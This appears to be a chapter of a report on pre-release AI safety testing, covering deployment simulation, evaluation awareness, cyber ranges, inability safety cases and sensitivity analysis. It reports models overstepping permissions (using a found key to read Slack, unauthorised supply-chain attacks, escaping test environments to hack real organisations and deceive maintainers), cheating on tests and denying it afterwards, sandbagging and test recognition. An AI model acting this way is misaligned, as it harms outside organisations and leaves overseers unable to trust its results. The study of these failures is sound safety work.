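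The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, has a similar weakness because it labeled both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the predicted and measured rates will agree perfectly, but both will be half the true rate. Agreement shows that the simulation predicts the grader's labels, so people have to check the grader separately, for instance by labeling a sample of the same replies themselves. OpenAI had previously validated its graders for other safety reports. For several categories, the grader also depends on the model's written reasoning. To identify a fabricated fact, it looks for signs in the reasoning that the model knew the statement was false, and a future model might not write those signs down.

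### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and the test would then understate the risk. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of current models.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They then searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the answer.

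| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9 to 100% | 0 to 26.8% | 0.84 to 76% |

Models can recognize conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Some real conversations also look like tests, for example when a student pastes in homework. The replayed conversations contain the same homework and typing errors as real ones, so it isn't surprising that GPT-5.2 could hardly tell them apart.

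In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A candidate model would instead read earlier replies written by another model. Those replies could give it a clue, and the GPT-5.2 result doesn't cover that possibility. The second and third measures count only what a model writes in its reasoning.

Software faults can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant noted that models mention tests, even in real use, when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. He thought this explained why models showed less awareness of being tested in the simulation, which used fewer tools. If he is right, removing every fault from a simulator makes the model less suspicious but also removes a situation in which it might misbehave.

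### Simulated software tools

Chat is easy to simulate because the model only has to write a reply. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Replaying the task on live systems would be dangerous because the unreleased model could delete data or leak a password. Rebuilding every system exactly as it was during the original task is usually impossible.

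OpenAI's answer is to let a second language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate asks to open a file, the second model writes what the computer would probably have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5, the candidate, now redid the last part of each run. They gave the simulator four aids:

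- the original run, so that the same request could get the same answer, including the same network failure
- a copy of the project's files as they were at the time, in which the simulator could run harmless commands
- a searchable collection of tool requests and responses from other runs
- access to some network services, with permission to read but not to change anything.

To test the realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same run and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time, so it could usually tell them apart. With all four aids, it chose the simulated ending 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

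A weak judge would also do no better than chance. The 11.6 per cent result shows that this judge could recognise a poor simulation, but a stronger judge might have found clues that it missed. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. A replay of GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs provides better evidence, with rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

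An average over 120,000 runs can also hide the cases that matter most. The original run helps the simulator when the candidate behaves much like the old model, but the researchers note that it helps less when the candidate takes a very different path. A model that starts searching for passwords has left the original path, so the simulator may be least realistic then. Testers could have the judge score runs with serious misbehaviour separately.

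OpenAI used the method again for its current main model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's count was 53 per cent lower, but with counts this small the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key in a running service and, without asking permission, used it to read Slack messages as that service. Although Astra had fewer flags in total, it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys.

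Astra also seemed more aware of the test. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. These figures come from the models' own reasoning, so they aren't comparable with the 5.1 per cent in the chat study, where a separate copy guessed. The judge, this time based on GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI considers this result more informative because several different models had produced the original work.

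Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the simulation. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. That makes the explanation less likely, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, so the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that Astra was unaware of the test than it was for earlier models.

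### Simulated users

Deployment simulation stops after the candidate model's first reply, so it doesn't show how the user would react. It samples messages from late in conversations as well as early ones, but the old model wrote the earlier replies. Suppose the old chatbot tended to give in when customers demanded refunds that the rules didn't allow, and the candidate refuses firmly at the first request. The simulation will include conversations in which the chatbot has already half promised a refund, which the candidate would rarely have done. It will include few of the angry messages that follow a firm refusal, because the old chatbot seldom refused.

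To continue the conversation, testers need someone to write the customer's next message. Real people can do this, as in an operator trial, but they are slow and expensive. The alternative is a simulated user, a language model told to play a person with a particular goal, information and perhaps temper. OpenAI lists such tests for GPT-5.5, in which simulated users played adversarial roles in conversations about mental health.

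In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This suggests that one reply is enough to estimate how often a misbehaviour occurs per reply in ordinary chat. It may not be enough for a harm that builds up over a conversation. If a companion chatbot encourages dependence in 1 reply out of 1,000, and the replies are independent, about 3 per cent of its 30-reply conversations will contain an example. If each example makes the user more attached and more likely to invite the next, the share of users harmed could be very different from an estimate based on the single-reply rate.

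Simulating users with a language model adds assumptions about what users can do. The model may describe the problem clearly, remember the order number and read every line of a long answer, while many customers do none of these things. Testers can check how much this matters by giving real people and simulated users the same tasks with the same chatbot, then comparing how many finish, how many give up and what they ask for along the way.

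Suppose a shop does this with two versions of its chatbot. Version A gives short answers, while Version B explains everything.

| | Tasks completed with simulated customers | Tasks completed with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80% | 74% |
| Version B | 86% | 67% |

The simulated customers succeed more often than real ones with both versions. The shop could correct for this if the error were constant, but it is larger for Version B because real customers stop reading that version's long answers. As a result, the simulation picks the wrong version. If the shop had compared real and simulated customers on Version A alone, it would have found a modest error of six points and might have trusted the simulation to judge Version B. The shop should repeat the comparison whenever a new version changes what users have to read, remember or decide.

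Real and simulated customers can also have the same completion rate but fail for different reasons. Real customers may lose patience, while simulated ones may follow their instructions too literally. Shortening the chatbot's answers would then help the real customers but have no effect on the simulated ones. The shop should therefore compare the reasons for failure as well as the number of failures. If the agent issues refunds, the shop should also compare the simulated customers with dishonest real ones, since a model playing a polite customer won't try to claim two refunds with the same receipt.

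### Old conversations and new abilities

The main assumption behind deployment simulation is that people will use the new model as they used the old one. But people learn what a chatbot can do and stop asking for what it can't. If the shop's old chatbot could only answer questions, its records will contain few requests to change a delivery address or cancel half an order. Once the new chatbot can do both, customers will start asking it to, and the old records give little evidence of how it will handle those requests.

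Let *s* be the share of new kinds of request after release, *r*₀ the misbehaviour rate on old kinds and *r*₁ the rate on new kinds. The overall rate is

(1 − *s*)*r*₀ + *s r*₁.

Suppose a perfect replay gives *r*₀ as 10 per 100,000, while the true *r*₁ is 200 per 100,000. If 8 per cent of requests are new, the overall rate is about 25 per 100,000, two and a half times the forecast. Oversampling risky conversations helps with rare failures of a known kind, but it doesn't correct this underestimate, because it can only give more weight to conversations that took place.

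Williams and colleagues similarly warn against reading their own forecasts as "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do or access, because the four GPT-5 releases were fairly similar products. They add that world events, new connections to other software, changes in privacy rules and the time of year can also alter what people ask. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to test GPT-5.5, it likewise cautioned that the results reflected one point in time.

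The researchers also made forecasts from older conversations, using WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 of chats that volunteers agreed to publish in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 100,000 of these conversations, they forecast misbehaviour rates for three GPT-5 models with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The extra error can't all be attributed to age, because the volunteers may ask for different things than other users. Still, forecasts from conversations two or three years old were useful for ordinary chat, and an outside auditor can make them without OpenAI's private records. Outside auditors usually can't read the model's reasoning either, and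 for the dishonesty categories, losing access to it raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Today's ChatGPT users, like WildChat users, type a message and read a reply. An agent that works alone for hours is a larger change from WildChat conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It now says a test is most useful when it matches real use in both the kinds of task and the length of the runs.

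Before trusting a replay of recent conversations, a developer can compare the candidate's abilities with the old model's. If the candidate only writes better answers, those conversations are probably a fair sample. If it can also spend money, the developer needs separate scenarios for spending, written by people who have thought about how it could go wrong. The developer also needs a limited release with low spending limits, which will produce the first real conversations about spending. The developer can then replay those with the next version.

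## Estimating the abilities of the AI, its attackers and its defenders

Suppose the town wants to know whether an attacker could use an AI agent to break into the network that controls its thirty shuttles. The supplier builds a simulated copy of the network and lets an agent attack it ten times, and every attempt fails. Before the town relies on this result, it should ask how good the agent's instructions and tools were, how long each attempt could last, and how closely the simulated defences matched the real ones.

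### What a failed attempt shows

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing power that testers use to get the best performance from a model. A failed attempt shows only that the model didn't succeed with the elicitation used in that test. An attacker with better tools or more time may succeed with the same model.

Making more attempts can, by itself, greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all ten attempts 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who ran it fifty times would have a 92 per cent chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody reacted to the failures.

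The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limit on an agent's computing effort changes how difficult a task it can solve. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into one of the institute's simulated company networks in all 12 runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the testers had stopped every run at 70 million tokens, they would have recorded about half of these successes as failures.

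Testers can measure how much each part of the set-up contributes. The US Department of Energy describes a tool, Stormbreaker, that lets them change one component at a time, such as the prompt or the tools, and compare the results. They can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. The town would learn more from this than from ten failures at a single level of difficulty. An agent that reaches the dispatch computer nine times out of ten and fails only at the last password is much closer to success than one that never gets past the first.

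A model may also fail because it recognises the test or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts and bigger budgets don't help if the model is sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

### The argument from inability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do something dangerous. UK AISI published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in November 2024. The argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to show that the model has good intentions or that its safeguards work. If an agent can't break into the shuttle network, for example, a malicious user can't use it to do so even if its safeguards fail.

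To get from ten failed attempts to that conclusion, however, the supplier has to assume that:

- the testers got as much out of the agent as an attacker would
- the real network is at least as hard to attack as the simulated one
- nobody will give the agent better tools, further training or a skilled human partner
- the attacker has no easier way to use the agent, such as having it trick an employee into revealing a password
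- the result will still hold when the supplier next runs the test.

A safety margin can allow for some of these assumptions being wrong. Let *h* be the measured ability, *g* the factor by which better prompting and tools could raise it, and *H* the level at which the harm becomes possible. If the developer also wants to release later models under the same argument, let *d* be the time in which their ability doubles and *T* the time until the next test. The argument then requires

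*h* × *g* × 2^(*T*/*d*) < *H*.

One measure of ability is the 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs. Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours, better tools could double it, and new generations double it again every four months. With eight months until the next test, the developer has to allow for 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 hours. If the harm becomes possible at 30 hours, the argument fails, even though the measured ability is a sixth of that level. Testing again after four months instead of eight would reduce the allowance to 20 hours.

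The doubling time in this example is an assumption, but UK AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own doubles every few months. The value of *H* is harder to support, since nobody has measured which time horizon makes a serious attack possible. A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a larger *g*, because anyone can then train the model further.

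METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used an argument of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and spread. It judged the new model a low-risk increment, partly because OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or access. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A cautious tester would start the calculation from 350 minutes, more than twice the central estimate.

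### An external review of Google DeepMind's argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Its stealth must match that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness is roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is operating. DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

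*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by a team of six, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use.

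DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. Inside a company, it would also have tools, memory, access permissions and people checking its output. The reviewers' diagram of such a system has eleven components, and the tests covered one. A model that can't work out a network's layout by itself could still get it from its instructions if an engineer has pasted it there.

The reviewers also challenged the logic. If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. But if some harms require only stealth and others only situational awareness, the developer has to show that the model lacks both. Tests of these two abilities can't rule out harms that require neither.

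As a counter-example, the reviewers cite the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. They also cite Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 when its faulty trading software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. This example is weaker because the loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both failures were accidents, but CrowdStrike still supports the objection, because a model that deliberately wrote such an update would only have to get it past the ordinary checks, which might not take exceptional stealth.

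DeepMind expected its conclusion to cover immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that this period isn't tied to anything measurable, and that developers are working to improve some of the same abilities to make their products more useful. If ability doubled every four months, the argument would need a twofold margin before any allowance for better prompting.

DeepMind had already listed many of the weaknesses, including the possibility that better tools or sandbagging would make its tests understate the model's ability. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was only a research paper, it could reasonably omit a full list of hazards. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft.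 The reviewers describe no other exchange with the company, and their paper includes no reply to the objections.

### How scoring changes the measured ability

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

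| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR wrote that it did "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement".

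In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (6 out of 12) if the testers discard the 8 tasks on which it cheated. A gate that stops any model with a success rate above 40 per cent would pass this one only if cheating counted as failure.

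Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would have failed all 8 tasks. Discarding those tasks assumes it would have done as well on them as on the other 12, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard. In METR's case, discarding tasks also left no data for several of the most informative long ones. Repeating the tasks with the loopholes closed would give a better answer than any of the three rules.

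How testers should score cheating also depends on the danger they are testing for. If the concern is automated research, cheating should probably count as failure, because it doesn't show that the model can do the research. If the concern is cyberattacks, the testers should examine how the model cheated, because finding and exploiting a fault in the test may be the ability they are worried about.

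METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so the conclusion did not rest on METR's own measurement alone. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

More than one tester has found this problem. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), UK AISI found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The models often failed to admit it when the testers questioned them afterwards.

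### Simulated network attacks and assumed defenders

UK AISI tests longer attacks in a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent tries to break into. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one called The Last Ones, which represents a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. The agent has to complete the whole chain, so it can be good at most of the steps and still fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs.

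Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version of the same model in 6 of 10. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports the higher figure but treats it as unconfirmed. Even if that figure is right, two equally good versions with nine successes between them in twenty runs would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. The improvement is plausible, but more runs are needed to confirm it.

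A small gain at each step can also double the rate at which a model completes the whole task. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each one would finish them all about 30 per cent of the time, while a model with a 98.4 per cent chance would do so about 60 per cent of the time. A safety margin based on the completion rate could therefore disappear after a modest improvement in the model.

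UK AISI described The Last Ones as a "small, weakly defended network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. Let *s* be the completion rate in the range, and let *δ* be the chance that defenders notice and stop the attack at any one step. The chance that the attack succeeds is then

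*s*(1 − *δ*)³².

| Chance of stopping the attack at each step | If *s* is 30% | If *s* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 6% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |

These invented defenders affect the success rate more than the difference between the two versions does. A team that catches only one step in twenty reduces the better version's success rate from 60 to 12 per cent. The formula assumes that the agent doesn't try to hide and that defenders are equally likely to catch each step. Either assumption could be false, so a company that wants to use the lower figure should put its own security team in the simulation, as the town did with its shuttle supervisors.

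UK AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The institute spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results UK AISI published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The specialists' forecast proved wrong within months, which is a good reason to choose generous values for *g* and short intervals between tests.

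This result also depends on assumptions about the attacker and defender. Some made the attack easier than it should have been:

- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team and no human or AI response to an attack.
- The testers had switched off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login credentials.

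Other test conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Help Net Security reports that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so many attackers could afford to spend more. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results weren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

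The next version of Zero Energy will run tests from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This would measure the ability to get in separately from the ability to do damage afterwards.

The December result also shows how a finding that a model can't do something can mislead. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Three months later, the same model broke into UK AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because the targets were different and UK AISI's had the configuration error. But a reader who had applied the September finding to all hardened networks would have been wrong about UK AISI's.

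Before it released Astra, OpenAI had stopped arguing that the model was safe because it lacked dangerous abilities. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber ability, which includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. When a developer can't rule out such an ability, the case for release has to rest on safeguards.

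### GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with its cyber classifiers switched off. These programs detect and block dangerous requests and actions. The test ran entirely in simulation and included tempting targets that the model did not have permission to attack. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unauthorised attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope.

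Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply simulated a human supervisor who never refuses. If a real supervisor would have said no, and Astra would have obeyed, the test overstates the risk under close supervision. The test is more informative about agents that work overnight with nobody watching.

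The 29.2 per cent figure comes from a test without safeguards, so it shows what the model might do if they failed or someone removed them. It isn't a forecast for customers, who get a product with safeguards and mostly never give the model a hacking task. If those safeguards stopped 99 per cent of these attacks, the rate in this scenario would fall to about 0.3 per cent, but the test can't show whether they would stop 99 per cent or 60. Astra was also more inclined to attack than its predecessors in this scenario, though UK AISI warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

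To estimate the product's risk, testers need to repeat the same scenario with the safeguards on and try to get round them. OpenAI says it retests Astra against prompts that defeated earlier safeguards and can make the model refuse more requests from users the company considers high-risk. After the December tests, the company responded that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of its model and that the released one had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about ordinary users, but it is less reassuring if someone steals the model's weights and runs it without the protections.

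When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, it had found less serious misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol, the opposite of UK AISI's result. The two tests differed in their tasks as well as their safeguards, so Astra may be more careful in everyday programming and less careful in a hacking exercise. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its report that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". UK AISI's test is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra for security work than to one that wants help with spreadsheets.

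### Tests that reached real organisations

A simulated attack is safe only if nothing in it can affect the outside world. In 2026 several testers wrongly assumed that their tests met this condition. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's case, a configuration error had left another company's test environment connected to the open internet.

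UK AISI had a different kind of failure the same month, in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to its incident report, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions aimed at compromising real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Among other things, the models created false identities and deceived software maintainers.

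According to OpenAI, the testers wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover what the agents could do on the internet. The boundary therefore depended on the models correctly interpreting and following incomplete instructions. The software developer Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that the testers had also switched off the cyber classifiers.

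*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had described a similar danger in April. In one of its scenarios, a researcher tests an agent in a badly configured environment with too much access and an open internet connection. The reviewers listed skill in cyberattacks and long-term planning as necessary for serious harm in that scenario, but not stealth or situational awareness. The accident could therefore happen even if the developer was right that its model lacked stealth and situational awareness.

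Afterwards, UK AISI worked with GitHub, the software-sharing site where some of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users the agents had contacted. On 1 October UK AISI described security changes to its tests and the work that remained. It ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. OpenAI paused training in September after further incidents.

Switching off the internet protects outsiders, but it can also weaken the elicitation, because an agent that can't download a tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed. The September test of Astra avoided part of this problem by giving the model simulated internet targets. UK AISI also found that information from earlier incidents was useful for assessing the model's behaviour.

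Isolation needs testing before the agent starts. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite the initial countermeasures. The shuttle supplier could have an engineer try to reach an outside computer from inside the simulated network, using every account and tool that the agent will have. If the engineer succeeds, the supplier should fix the leak and repeat the test before letting the agent attack anything.

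## Testing the verdict against its assumptions and deciding

After the trials, a team can compare its forecast with its limit, but it could only partly check some of the figures behind the forecast. It can still work out how wrong each figure would have to be to turn a pass into a fail. *The Green Book* (2026), the British Treasury's guidance on proposals that use public money, tells officials to do the same check by testing how the result changes when important assumptions change and by calculating switching values. For the Treasury, a switching value is the point at which an option stops being worth the money. At a simulation gate, it is the value of one assumption at which the estimated risk *R(a)* reaches the limit *L*, with the other assumptions unchanged.

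### Listing the assumptions

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to pay its refunds. The agent would handle a million requests a month, and a failure means that it sends money to the wrong account. In simulation it fails in 2 of every 10,000 tasks. Human reviewers check the payments before the money leaves, and the shop assumes that they catch 90 per cent of the failures. The limit is 30 uncaught failures a month. The forecast is

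1,000,000 × 0.0002 × (1 − 0.90) = 20,

so the agent passes. Before relying on this, the shop lists its assumptions.

| Assumption | Value used | Source | Plausible range | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 1 million | Last year's sales | 0.9 to 1.3 million | Sales manager |
| Real failures for each simulated one | 1 | None | 0.8 to 1.4 | Head of testing |
| Share of failures that reviewers catch | 90% | A trial in which they caught 270 of 300 planted errors | 86 to 94% | Head of refunds |

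The second row is easy to overlook because the 1 was never entered into the simulator. The testers assumed that the simulator was exact when they used its failure rate unadjusted. The range for that row might come from errors in earlier forecasts, or from paired runs like those with the shuttle. The range in the third row can mostly be calculated, since chance alone could move a result of 270 out of 300 by about 3.4 percentage points either way.

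*The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to checking official analysis, recommends an "assumptions log" that records each assumption, its effect and reliability, when and why someone made it, and who signed it off. The shop's list also names an owner for each figure, such as the sales manager, who will hear about a Christmas campaign long before the testers do. The owner has to report when the figure stops being true.

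An outside authority can also use a list like this to decide where to look. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, an independent peer review of a nuclear plant's risk model lets NRC staff spend less time re-examining the whole model and more on its key assumptions. An AI regulator with a small staff could do the same.

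### Changing one assumption at a time

Let *N* be the number of requests a month, *k* the number of real failures for each simulated one, and *c* the share that reviewers catch. The forecast is then

uncaught failures = *N* × 0.0002 × *k* × (1 − *c*).

Setting this equal to 30 gives the switching values. With the other two assumptions unchanged, the verdict changes when reviewers catch less than 85 per cent of failures, when real failures exceed 1.5 times the simulated number, or when requests exceed 1.5 million. The forecast is 28 at the lowest plausible catch rate, 28 at the highest plausible ratio of real to simulated failures, and 26 at the highest plausible number of requests, so the agent passes all three tests.

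Each switching value depends on the other assumptions, as a hypothetical project in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows. The project needs an initial investment of £2 million and has a net benefit of £582,000, so the switching value for the investment is £2,582,000, an overrun of 29 per cent. If equipment costs 40 per cent more than forecast every year, the net benefit falls to £432,000, and the project can absorb an investment overrun of only about 22 per cent.

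For the refund agent, the share of failures that reviewers must catch rises quickly if the simulator understates how often the agent fails.

| Real failures for each simulated one | Failures a month | Share that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 85% |
| 1.5 | 300 | 90% |
| 3 | 600 | 95% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 98.5% |

In the second row, the assumed 90 per cent is only just enough. An error of that size would not be unusual, since Williams and colleagues had a median error of 1.5, in either direction, when they forecast misbehaviour in OpenAI's chatbots. In the last row, reviewers could miss only 3 failures in every 200, and nothing in the shop's trial suggests they are that good.

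### Changing several assumptions together

The agent passes when the shop changes one assumption at a time, but it fails when any two assumptions are at the worst ends of their ranges.

| Assumptions at the bad end of their range | Uncaught failures a month |
|---|---|
| Requests and simulator error | 36 |
| Requests and reviewers | 36 |
| Simulator error and reviewers | 39 |
| All three | 51 |

Simulator error alone adds 8 uncaught failures to the forecast of 20, and weaker reviewers alone also add 8, but together they add 19. Testing one assumption at a time is adequate for a linear model, in which each change has the same effect whatever the other values are. The shop's forecast isn't linear because it multiplies its assumptions.

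The gap grows with the number of assumptions. If three assumptions are the dimensions of a cube, with the chosen values at its centre, changing one at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three are wrong together. Every point tested lies within a ball that just touches the faces and fills about half the cube. With ten assumptions, the equivalent ball fills 0.25 per cent of the space. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced this argument, and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) used it in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, a review of 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. About a third of the papers changed one input at a time, although most of the models in the review were clearly not linear.

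Researchers have understandable reasons for changing one input at a time. It lets them know what caused a new result. Changing many inputs together is also more likely to make a model crash, although Saltelli and colleagues count that as an advantage because crashes expose programming errors.

The shop's problem is easier than the 0.25 per cent figure makes it look. The shop knows which direction is bad for each of its three assumptions, so it can find the worst combination with a single calculation. It would need to try many combinations if it didn't know the direction, as it wouldn't if more false alarms might either tire the reviewers or keep them alert.

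A corner is more likely when one error causes another. If the agent is weaker than the simulator suggested, it may also leave muddled records that take longer to check, so that reviewers have less time for each payment. Suppose every 10 per cent increase in failures lowers the share that reviewers catch by one percentage point. Then 1 − *c* is 0.1*k*, and with a million requests,

uncaught failures = 200*k* × 0.1*k* = 20*k*².

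The forecast now reaches 30 when *k* is about 1.22 instead of 1.5. Because 1.22 is within the plausible range, a simulator error that looked harmless on its own can reverse the verdict.

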